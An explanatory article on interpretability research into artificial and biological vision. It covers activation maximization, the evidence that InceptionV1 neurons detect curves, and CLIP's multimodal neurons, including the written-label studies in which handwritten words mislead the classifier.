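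A researcher can immediately calculate how strongly an image activates its target in an artificial network. Neuroscientists who use activation maximization can't do this for a brain, so they have to search for images using a model of the brain and then test the results on the brain itself. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) did both in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*.

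Shinkle and Lescroart started with functional MRI recordings of people watching film clips. Functional MRI estimates brain activity from changes in blood flow, measured in small blocks of the brain called voxels. For each film frame, they calculated about 78,000 activations in Inception V3, a successor to InceptionV1, and fitted a weighted sum of them to predict each voxel's response. They then used the 2017 method to search for images that maximized the predicted response of a voxel or a whole region.

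The images agreed with what neuroscientists already knew. Images for voxels in an early visual area had high-contrast patches in the expected part of the picture, and images for face-selective regions showed eyes and mouths. For the scanner test, Shinkle and Lescroart made images for five regions and showed them to two people. In both people, four of the five regions responded more to the images made for them than to those made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant for three regions in one person and for one region in the other.

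They also made images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four others. Three of the five regions, including a face-selective and a body-selective region, responded significantly more to the images made for them. The images therefore seem to capture something that different people's brains have in common.

These results confirm that the images can activate the brain regions they were made for, though less consistently for some regions than others. This is an achievement, because the search could have exploited errors in the model and produced images that had no effect on a brain. But the experiment compared them with images made for other regions, so it doesn't show that synthetic images work better than well-chosen photographs.

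It also leaves open what the regions represent. An image for a face-selective region contains eyes and mouths, but also particular colours, curves and textures, and the scanner measures the response to all of them together. To find out which matter, researchers would have to vary them separately, for example by rearranging the parts of a face while keeping its colours and textures. Shinkle and Lescroart acknowledge that their descriptions of the images are qualitative. Their images for some voxels just behind a scene-selective region resembled upright bodies, which nobody had reported before, and they treat this finding as a hypothesis that still has to be tested by experiment.

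## How was it established that some neurons detect curves?

InceptionV1 has a family of ten neurons whose synthetic images all show a curved line, each at a different angle. These images suggest that the neurons detect curves, and researchers have tested this hypothesis far more thoroughly than most that come from feature visualization. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, calls them probably the best characterized neurons in the network. Most of the evidence comes from a study that Nick Cammarata and other researchers at OpenAI published in 2020, which they expected to take a week but which took months.

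The ten neurons belong to the early layer mixed3b. According to Olah and colleagues, they respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each "neuron" is a channel, but the researchers measured its activation at single positions instead of averaging over the whole photograph, so each measurement depends on only a limited area of it.

Cammarata's team made four claims about these neurons:

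- Causality: they respond to curves themselves, rather than to something that tends to occur together with curves.
- Generality: they respond to many kinds of curve, over a wide range of radii and largely regardless of colour, brightness and texture.
- Purity: they have no meaningful second function.
- Family: together they cover all orientations.

Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a neuron that responded to both curves and car doors would satisfy causality and generality but not purity.

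### What the synthetic images showed

Activation maximization produced a curve every time the team ran it on one of these ten neurons, even when they added a term that rewarded differences between the images. It is therefore unlikely that any of them responds about as strongly to something other than curves, the way one InceptionV1 neuron responds to both cat faces and car fronts.

The images also contained details that the word "curve" doesn't suggest. The two sides of the line had contrasting colours, and short lines stuck out from it at right angles, a pattern the team called combing. Combing appears in curve neurons of many networks, including some trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. Nobody has settled why. It may reflect real objects, since wheels have spokes and clock rims have markings, or it may be a side effect of how the network builds the detector.

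Cammarata's team treated the synthetic images as evidence of causality, for the same reasons as *Zoom In*. They also acknowledged that a neuron might behave quite differently at ordinary activations, or respond weakly to something else that never appears in its synthetic images. To check, they measured its responses to photographs.

### Photographs at every level of activation

The team concentrated its most laborious work on neuron 379, one of the ten. This neuron is active in only about 11 per cent of cases across the dataset. Its value averages about −200 before the network replaces negative totals with zero, and strong positive values are exponentially rarer than weak ones. The team sampled photographs at random from the whole range of values, including negative ones.

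| Value for neuron 379 | What the photographs typically show |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | curves like the one in the synthetic image |
| Weakly positive | imperfect curves, for example too flat or at a slightly different angle |
| Near zero | straight lines or no arcs, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | curves more than 45 degrees off |

Someone who saw only the top row could not have known the rest, which made Zimmermann and colleagues' harder matching task difficult.

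People who browse photographs with a hypothesis in mind may see what they expect, so Cammarata also labelled more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing their activations. The sample included a fixed number from each band of 100 units of activation. He sorted the photographs into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The labels separated cleanly by activation. Photographs that activated the neuron strongly were reliably curves, but many that activated it less strongly had the label "unrelated".

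To examine these, the team used attribution, which calculates how much each part of a network contributed to a result. This is simple for one layer, because the neuron's value $z$ is a weighted sum of activations in the layer before it:

$$z = b + \sum_i w_i a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is an activation in the previous layer, $w_i$ its weight and $b$ a constant. Each product $w_i a_i$ is the amount that one input added or subtracted. The team then ran activation maximization on the combination of previous-layer neurons that had contributed, to produce a picture of the features in that photograph that affected neuron 379. These pictures revealed faint curves in many of the "unrelated" photographs. Many of the photographs that activate the neuron most strongly show clocks, but the pictures showed that it responds to the curve rather than the clock.

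This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is not independent. The labels came from one person, who had helped form the hypothesis and began to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves. The pictures used to correct his labels came from the network's own activations. A second person who hadn't seen those pictures could have checked whether the faint curves were really there.

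Strong activations are also so rare that most of the photographs labelled as curves seemed to fall where neuron 379 is barely active or inactive. The team blamed this partly on labelling errors, and for that reason did not calculate what share of all curves the neuron detects. Instead, they weighted each activation $x$ by how often it occurs, $p(x)$, and asked how much each kind of photograph contributes to the neuron's average output:

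$$\mathbb{E}[x] = \int x \, p(x)\, dx$$

Suppose that out of 1,000 positions, 890 give an activation of 0, 100 give 10, and 10 give 150. The strongest activations occur at only 1 per cent of positions but supply 60 per cent of the total (1,500 of 2,500). For neuron 379, curves and imperfect curves supplied 55 per cent. Cammarata's team considered this consistent with a curve detector and attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise. That other 45 per cent is the weakest point in the case for purity. If half of it came from mislabelled curves, more than a fifth of the neuron's output would still come from something else.

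### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

Clean curves are rare in photographs, and nobody has recorded their radius or angle. The team therefore wrote a program to draw curves and used it to vary orientation and curvature separately, as neuroscientists had done when studying curve-detecting cells in animals.

The best evidence for generality came from simple drawings of curves. The most effective drawings activated a neuron up to 24 standard deviations more than the average photograph did, and they had about the same orientation and curvature as the neuron's synthetic image. Each neuron responded to a narrow range of orientations but a wide range of radii. The range of orientations was wider for more strongly curved lines, because they contain more orientations, up to a full circle, which contains them all. Filling in the shape or changing its colour made little difference.

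A neuron with this pattern might need only an edge at the right angle rather than a curve. To check, the team drew corners made of two straight lines. A corner activated the neuron to some extent when one of its sides lay along the preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole corner came closest to that curve. Each step of rounding the corner raised the neuron's strongest response. Edges therefore explain some of the activation, but a smooth arc produces more.

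The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations. The team varied only these two properties and expected that someone free to change every pixel could find worse cases. Like feature visualizations, the best drawings activate the neurons far more than ordinary photographs do. They show which shapes the neurons respond to, but the labelled photographs better indicate how cleanly the neurons detect curves in practice.

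To test whether the ten neurons form a family, the team used tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response against one property of the stimulus. They chose photographs that activated one of the neurons, rotated them in steps, and recorded the activations of all ten neurons. Each neuron's tuning curve had a single bump around its preferred orientation. As one neuron's activation fell, the neuron for the next orientation became more active.

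Rotating a photograph is also a good test of whether the curve causes the neuron to fire, because it changes the curve's angle but keeps the object, its colours and its material. If a neuron responded to the metal of a clock's rim, for instance, turning the photograph should make little difference to its response.

But the coverage was uneven. Ten evenly spaced neurons would be 36 degrees apart, but the measured tuning curves left two large gaps and some smaller ones. The team noted that mixed3b also has "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two quite different orientations and partly fill the gaps.

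### Reading the algorithm from the weights

The tests so far examine only the neuron's inputs and outputs. Because mixed3b is only a few layers from the pixels, the team could also examine how the network calculates the output. Olah and colleagues describe how a simpler curve detector in an earlier layer connects to a full one in mixed3b through a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position. The positive weights form a curve when the two detectors have similar orientations, and the weights along that curve are negative when the orientations are opposite.

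As a simplified example, suppose a curve passes through five positions and the constant $b$ is −100. The simpler detectors add 40 at each position with a matching piece of curve and subtract 40 at each position with an opposing piece. A complete curve gives $5 \times 40 - 100 = 100$. A fragment covering two positions gives −20, which the network replaces with zero. A complete curve facing the other way gives −300. The real neuron shows the same pattern, with its most negative values for opposing curves.

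The next layers use the curve detectors to build neurons that detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces, as one would expect. Olah and colleagues found no sign in the weights of a second cause of activation, but they say that they don't understand what many of the smaller weights do and that they can't exclude a rare one. The weights are still useful evidence for purity because they don't depend on which photographs someone examined.

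In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) traced the calculation from the pixels to the curve detectors. Edge detectors combine into detectors for lines and small curves, and these combine into the full curve detectors. Most steps use rotated copies of the same pattern of weights, so someone who understands one copy largely understands the others. This reduces the number of weights to explain by a factor of about 50.

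They then tested their understanding by building curve detectors. They set the weights according to the algorithm they had described, instead of training a network or copying the weights of InceptionV1. Olah says in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that this involved hundreds of neurons in five layers, and that a small Python program filled in the roughly 50,000 weights.

When tested on drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, the artificial neurons responded approximately as the originals did, but they did not reproduce the originals' tolerance of different colours and textures. The hand-built network is strong evidence that the described algorithm is enough to detect curves, and that the researchers had not just found a plausible interpretation of the weights they were looking at. It is weaker evidence that the description is complete, because the drawings varied in the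 properties that the algorithm was meant to handle. Photographs also vary in colour and texture, and the neurons' unexplained weights may matter more there.

### More curve detectors than neurons

In 2024, Gorton studied the same layers with sparse autoencoders. She trained one for each of the first five layers, using 5 billion sets of activations per layer. For mixed3b, she used only the branch with five-by-five filters, where earlier work had found most of the curve detectors. To judge what a feature responds to, she relied mainly on synthetic images and on photographs from ten bands covering the feature's whole range of activation. For the curve features, she also used the drawn curves from the 2020 study.

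Some of the features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at orientations that fell in gaps between the ten neurons' tuning curves. The network already detected these curves, but had no single neuron dedicated to them.

Gorton also found that one of the double curve neurons divided mainly into three features, two that each responded to a single curve and one that still responded to both. She suspected that the third feature was an error of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. As the penalty increased, the highest activation of the double curve feature fell, while those of the single curve features rose. This supports her suspicion, although a strong penalty can also suppress a genuine feature. She describes the paper as a very early report that gives examples without defending a general trend.

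These results don't contradict the purity claim, which concerned the ten neurons and not the double ones, and the features that match the ten support it. The family claim needs revision because the ten neurons alone do not cover all orientations evenly, and combinations of other neurons provide part of the coverage. If some of those combinations also include neurons from the ten, a known curve neuron would carry a small share of the signal for a neighbouring orientation. That would make it slightly impure, but it would still be responding to curves.

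*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper co-authored by Cammarata, questions whether separate detectors are the right description. It argues that neurons and sparse autoencoder features both give a "fractured view" of one continuous structure. Its alternative to a sparse autoencoder groups combinations of neurons into blocks that switch on together. In InceptionV1, a single block responded to curves at every orientation. As a drawn curve was rotated through a full circle, the block's output traced a closed loop.

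They described this loop as a sum of waves that repeat once, twice, three times or more per turn. The first three kinds accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variation, 89 per cent in total. Smooth tuning curves would produce mostly slow waves in any case, so these percentages alone say little about the mechanism. The waves do suggest an explanation for an old puzzle, however. In the layers before mixed3b, some curve neurons also respond to curves facing the opposite way, 180 degrees from their preferred orientation. Fel and colleagues propose that such neurons draw on the wave that repeats twice per turn. Two invented neurons illustrate the difference:

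| Angle from preferred orientation | $\cos\theta + 0.5\cos 2\theta$ | $0.5\cos\theta + \cos 2\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 90° | −0.5 | −1 |
| 180° | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Once the network has replaced negative values with zero, the neuron in the middle column responds only near its preferred orientation. The one on the right also has a weaker response on the opposite side. Both take their values from the same two waves. On this account, "a neuron for curves at 40 degrees" correctly describes what the neuron does, but the variable the network represents is orientation in general.

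### How much of the case depends on the synthetic images?

The hypothesis that these neurons detect curves came from the synthetic images and the photographs that activated the neurons most strongly. Cammarata's team say they understood the basics at first glance, and that months of experiments largely confirmed them. But curves were a likely guess anyway. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, an article from the same research programme, notes that scientists had already found curve detectors in the visual cortex of animals. Someone who had looked only at the photographs might have first guessed that the neurons detect clocks, then noticed that the other photographs had only an arc in common.

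Most of the case that these neurons detect curves would hold without the synthetic images. Drawn curves are better evidence of causality than a synthetic image, because the experimenter changes one property at a time and sees the effect. The drawings are also the evidence for generality, while the claim that the neurons form a family is based on their tuning curves, and the account of their algorithm is based on the weights. The synthetic images rule out a second trigger of similar strength, but the remaining doubts about whether the neurons respond only to curves concern weaker triggers.

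Two parts of the case would be harder to replace. The first is the attribution pictures, which are made by activation maximization. The team used them to explain why so many "unrelated" photographs activated neuron 379, and without them the hand-labelled results would look less favourable. The team could have listed the contributing neurons instead, but the second part is its use of synthetic images as names for the neurons in earlier layers.

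The other part is combing, a preference for short lines perpendicular to the curve. An experimenter who believes that a neuron detects curves has no reason to add these lines to drawings, but a search that is free to change every pixel can reveal the preference. This is an advantage of synthetic images over drawings, and it fits their role as a source of hypotheses. The synthetic images can't show whether combing matters when the network processes photographs.

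### Why curves were a favourable case

A short program can draw a curve with any radius and angle, but no such program exists for most of the things that later layers respond to. Olah gives the example of a neuron that seems to detect dog heads but might detect snouts with some surroundings, or a kind of fur found only on heads. He thinks the synthetic image settles the question because it shows a snout, eyes and fur arranged like a head. By the standard of the curve experiments, the image would only be a starting point for testing. Olah and colleagues suggest rendering a three-dimensional model of a dog's head from different angles, which takes much more work than drawing arcs.

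Neurons become harder to interpret even one layer after mixed3b. One neuron there seemed to detect upward-facing curves but also responded to curves at two other angles. In photographs, it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so Cammarata's team concluded that "tilted circle" describes it better. Further on, the network has a neuron for cars, but in the next layer it spreads the same information over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. Even careful tests of each of those neurons alone would not clearly show how the network represents cars.

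*High-Low Frequency Detectors* addresses the worry that such methods work only for features people would have guessed. It describes 15 neurons in the layer before mixed3b that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which probably helps the network find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds. Nobody had expected these neurons, which makes them a good answer to the worry, but they are also close to the input, so they provide no evidence about later layers.

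In 2020, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80 per cent of those in the early layers. The first five layers have 1,056 neurons, so by that estimate the team understood only about a quarter of the rest. The team had also seen similar curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, but called this evidence anecdotal. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reported progress with sparse autoencoders, but still listed understanding the whole network as future work.

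## What did the images reveal about neurons that respond to both pictures and words?

Simple drawings helped test the curve detectors, but neurons that seem to respond to a comic-book hero or a country need other tests. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described many of these neurons in CLIP, a model that OpenAI had announced two months earlier. The evidence included synthetic images, labelled photographs and the neurons' effects on the model's output, and it led to a prediction that anyone could test with pen and paper.

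### How CLIP works

CLIP consists of two networks. One converts an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. Training on images and captions from the internet adjusts both networks so that an image's list resembles the list for its own caption more than those for other captions. To classify a photograph, a user writes a short description of each possible category, and the model selects the description whose list is most similar to the photograph's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no extra training on those categories.

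Goh and colleagues studied only the image network, mainly in RN50x4, an enlarged ResNet-50. Their "neurons" are the roughly 2,560 channels of its last convolutional layer.

The term "multimodal neuron" comes from neuroscience. In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues reported cells in the human brain that responded to photographs, drawings and the written name of a particular person, such as the actor Halle Berry. Goh and colleagues used the term for artificial neurons that respond to one subject in the same three forms. For the artificial neurons, the written name has to appear inside the picture because the image network never receives the caption.

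### The Spider-Man neuron

Their main example, neuron 244, responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to a picture of the word "spider". It also responds to other heroes and villains from the Spider-Man films and comics. For comparison, they showed a person-detecting neuron in InceptionV1, which responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

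According to the article's credits, Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh first noticed the neuron in natural exemplars, not in a synthetic image. To survey the layer, the researchers then looked at each neuron's synthetic images, its natural exemplars, and the English words that activated it most when a program wrote them on blank pictures.

Pictures of written words are the best evidence that the neuron responds to text. A picture of the word "spider" contains only text, whereas a photograph of a Spider-Man poster may contain a costume, a spider and the name together.

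### Steering the search towards faces or text

A single synthetic image may mix the things a neuron responds to or show only one of them, so Goh and colleagues developed faceted feature visualization, which steers the search towards one theme at a time. OpenAI's summary shows results for text, faces, logos, architecture, indoor scenes and nature.

To steer towards faces, the researchers first collect photographs of faces. They train a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum, to tell these photographs from others by the activations in one of the network's earlier layers. Let $a = g(x)$ be those activations for image $x$, let $h(a)$ be the activation of the neuron that they produce, and let $w$ be the weights of the probe. The search maximizes

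$$h(a) + w^\top\big(a \odot \nabla h(a)\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The gradient $\nabla h(a)$ measures how much each earlier activation affects the neuron. Goh and colleagues also tried the simpler objective $h(a) + w^\top a$, but its pictures were much worse. They think the gradient acts as a filter that reduces the influence of activations irrelevant to the neuron.

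A simplified case shows what the filter does. Suppose the neuron's activation is a weighted sum of earlier features, $h(a) = \sum_i v_i a_i$, so that the gradient is just the list of weights $v_i$. The objective then becomes

$$\sum_i (1 + w_i)\, v_i\, a_i$$

The last three columns of this constructed example show how strongly each kind of search rewards a feature.

| Feature | Neuron's weight $v_i$ | Probe's weight $w_i$ | No steering | Simple steering | Faceted |
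|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider's legs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Masked face | 0.1 | 9 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 1 |
| Smiling face | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Landscape | −0.5 | −3 | −0.5 | −3.5 | 1 |

Simple steering would add a smiling face that has no effect on the neuron. The faceted objective leaves that face out, which supports the researchers' explanation of the filter. But the objective rewards the masked face as much as the spider's legs, although the neuron responds to the legs ten times as strongly. Because the product of two negative weights is positive, the objective also rewards the landscape, which lowers the neuron's activation. It rewards the landscape only when the probe's weight is below −1, so this may be rare in practice.

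A face in a picture steered towards faces is therefore weak evidence that the neuron responds to faces. Differences between the pictures for different neurons are more informative. When Goh and colleagues steered different emotion neurons towards faces, the pictures showed smiling, crying or wide-eyed shock. The steering was the same, so the expressions probably came from the neurons. A useful control would be to apply the same steering to neurons that don't respond to photographs of faces and see whether faces still appear.

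Occasionally, an image contained something the researchers could not have expected. One of the first synthetic images for a neuron associated with South Africa included the word "Imbewu", which they later learned was the name of a South African television drama. A prior can make letters more likely to appear, but it is very unlikely to have produced that name.

### Photographs across the whole range

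For a few neurons, Nick Cammarata repeated the blind labelling he had done for the curve detectors, again with a fixed number of images from each band of activation. Filling the most extreme bands required searching millions of images.

One neuron responds to Donald Trump, the only person for whom the researchers found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. Cammarata labelled about 650 images for it. Among those that produced activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero, more than 90 per cent were related to Trump. The neuron also responded, more weakly, to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. To compare people fairly in similar settings, the team searched the web for photographs of each one giving a speech at a microphone.

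The labelling also revealed that images related to Black and gay rights produced strongly negative values, which no picture of the maximum could show. There were only four such images, so the researchers collected the top ten search results for each topic without looking at the activations. These images reliably gave values about 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero.

An image of a neuron's strongest response can be misleading because it may leave out what the neuron responds to most of the time. For a neuron associated with East Africa, the highest activations in a sample of more than 400 images came from flags, country names and other national symbols. At medium activations, which are much more common, the neuron seemed to respond mostly to people's ethnicity.

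As with the curve detectors, the labels don't show what share of a category activates the neuron.

### From neurons to the model's answers

The researchers also examined what the neurons do to CLIP's answers. Ignoring where things are in the picture, they approximated the match between an image and a text as

$$\text{score} \approx \frac{x_{\text{img}}^\top W x_{\text{text}}}{\|x_{\text{img}}\|\,\|x_{\text{text}}\|}$$

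Here $x_{\text{img}}$ lists the neurons' activations, $x_{\text{text}}$ represents the text, and $W$ is a matrix of weights calculated from the network. For any text, $W x_{\text{text}}$ gives each neuron's weight in the score.

Some of these neurons respond to emotions. One neuron, for surprise, responds to shocked faces, even when most of the face is hidden, and to written slang such as "OMG!". When researchers searched for the text that best matched a neuron for shock, one result began with "omg!", though they had hand-picked the published results from a set of 28. Less common emotions seemed to correspond to combinations of neurons. The text "I feel bored", for example, gave large weights to neurons for relaxation and grumpiness.

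Because the formula is approximate, the researchers tested each published combination by raising the activation of its most important neuron while the network processed a blank image. The score for the emotion word rose in each case. This is direct evidence that the neuron affects the answer, and neither a synthetic image nor a labelled photograph can provide such evidence. The test does not show that the combination is complete, and the researchers had removed by hand some neurons that responded to pairs of letters.

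### The written-label test

If a written word activates the same neuron as an object, and that neuron contributes to the object's score, writing the word on something else should mislead the classifier. The idea also came from Alec Radford, who developed CLIP. He had noticed that the model was learning to read, and he proposed the test after the team found that CLIP was using text to classify images.

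Goh and colleagues first put handwritten labels on ordinary objects. In the best-known case, described in the Alignment Newsletter, the model correctly classified a Granny Smith apple, but labeled it an "iPod" with near certainty when the apple had a piece of paper on it with the word "iPod".

To measure how often this works, the researchers wrote a program that added a word to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, at the same eight places in each. The text changed about 7 or 8 per cent of the pixels. An attack succeeded if the target became the most likely category when it hadn't been before. These results are for a linear probe trained to classify ImageNet photographs from CLIP's activations.

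| Text added | Target category | How the researchers found it | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | from a neuron | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | by trying category names | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | from a neuron | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | from a neuron | 36.4% |

The dollar signs have the lowest success rate but are the most interesting evidence, because a classifier that only matched written words with category names would not be expected to answer "piggy bank". The researchers chose dollar signs because one neuron responds both to piggy banks and to words and symbols for money. The success rates are not typical of all words, because the team selected attacks that worked.

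A successful prediction of this kind supports the account of the neurons better than synthetic images do. The search that makes a synthetic image continues until the neuron responds, so a strong response to that image is expected. The written-label test could have failed, for example if the object in the photograph had affected the model's answer more than the word did. The test also used pictures that were not optimized for the neuron, and it measured the model's answer instead of the neuron's activation.

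A larger test with real labels gave similar results. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photographs of objects next to sticky notes with unrelated handwritten words. They made a control version of each photograph by covering the word with the colour of the note. When OpenAI's RN50, a smaller relative of RN50x4, had to choose between the object and the word, it chose the object for 97.76 per cent of the control photographs but only 36.61 per cent of those with visible words.

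Neither test shows that the multimodal neurons cause the errors. A network that read words with one set of neurons and recognized objects with another could make the same errors if both sets affected the score. To find out, researchers would have to change the parts that respond to text and see whether the errors disappear.

### Objections

Rohin Shah argued in the Alignment Newsletter that it is too strong to say that CLIP "thinks" it is looking at an iPod, because the picture contains both an apple and the word "iPod" and the model has to describe it with one category. A week later, he reported that better-worded descriptions greatly reduced such errors. The newsletter also reported that when Stanislav Fort added correct handwritten labels to photographs from ten categories, CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37 to 100 per cent. These tests show that written words strongly affect CLIP's scores,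 as the account of the neurons predicts, but they don't show that the model can't tell a label from an object.

Another concern is that the article features striking neurons. Its diagram of neuron families is a hand-organized selection, and the researchers illustrated each neuron with whichever synthetic image, ordinary or faceted, showed it best. They partly addressed this by judging a sample of 50 neurons, of which they considered 76 per cent interpretable, 18 per cent polysemantic but with interpretable facets, and 6 per cent uninterpretable. Because the sample is small, the share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64 to 88 per cent. The 76 per cent figure also depends on the researchers' judgement, and "interpretable" doesn't mean that a neuron responds to photographs, drawings and words alike.

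Even a perfect list of neurons would not fully explain the model. CLIP has no dedicated neuron for most of the people it recognizes. According to OpenAI's summary, the model could often recognize San Francisco in a photograph, but the team found neither a neuron for the city nor an obvious combination of concepts such as "California" and "city".

Names can also suggest more than the evidence shows. The article says that the Spider-Man neuron "knows his secret identity, Peter Parker", but the evidence is only that it responds to certain pictures and words. What the article calls the East Africa neuron apparently responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", though Ghana is in West Africa. Goh and colleagues said they lacked the cultural knowledge to explain how the model's three Africa neurons differ. They avoided the term "concept neuron" because it might encourage people to read too much into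 the neurons. They preferred to compare the neurons with the topics that language models learn, which group related words.

Some neurons respond to subjects that are only superficially related. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Goh and colleagues called such neurons "conjoined" and suggested that the network may at first have failed to distinguish the written words and later learned more about each subject separately. They could not rule out coincidence, because each subject has so many aspects that two subjects will often share one.

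### What later research changed

Similar neurons exist in other kinds of model. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) found them in a language model that was trained only on text and then connected to an image network. Changing the neurons' activations could remove a concept from the model's captions, so they affect its output. *Better Together* (2025) studied a model trained on images and text without matching pairs. Across 690 clips from television shows, most of its neurons had correlated activations for the picture and the transcript of the spoken words. This suggests that such neurons can develop without matched captions, although responding to a transcript is different from reading a word in a photograph.

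Sensitivity to written labels depended heavily on training. Westerhoff and colleagues tested two models with the same design, ViT-L-14. The one trained by OpenAI scored 40.14 per cent on the labelled photographs, and the one trained on another dataset scored 74.68 per cent. Both scored above 99 per cent on the control version. Across 99 models of this general type, labels reduced accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. OpenAI's more recent GPT-4o, which answers questions about pictures, lost less than 3 points. The effect is therefore common in models like CLIP, but it is not the same size in all of them as in the original model.

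Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, trained sparse autoencoders with 30,000 features on the last layer of several vision-transformer versions of CLIP, then estimated how much each feature contributed to a particular answer. Hundreds of features contributed in unexpected ways, many of them because of words with several meanings, compound nouns or visible text. The odd connections that Goh and colleagues noticed in a few neurons therefore seem to be part of a wider pattern. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) encourages sparse features during CLIP's training instead of adding an autoencoder later. It reports that the features are interpretable and apply to both images and text, and that the model performs competitively.

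The biggest revision concerns how the network recognizes written words. A vision transformer moves information between image patches through attention heads, and each layer has several working in parallel. *Dyslexify* (2025) trained simple classifiers on every layer to identify the word written in a picture. Information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network, and the attention layers seemed to add it.

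Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found that CLIP reads text and recognizes objects largely in different attention heads. They used a method similar to a sparse autoencoder to split each head's output into features. In some heads, most features responded to similar-looking objects. In others, the images that activated a feature had little in common except similar written text. They then reduced the reading heads' attention to the image patches. Accuracy on objects with misleading written labels improved by up to 46.9 per cent across five versions of CLIP, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by at most about 1 per cent.

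This intervention, of a kind the 2021 study lacked, confirms that parts of the network that respond to text cause many of the errors. It also suggests that the network recognizes written words outside its multimodal neurons. The neurons that Goh and colleagues described are in the last convolutional layer, where information from separate routes could already have been combined. That would explain why one neuron responds to both a spider and the word "spider", but it is still a hypothesis for their model, RN50x4, which is mainly a convolutional network, because Liu and colleagues studied vision transformers.
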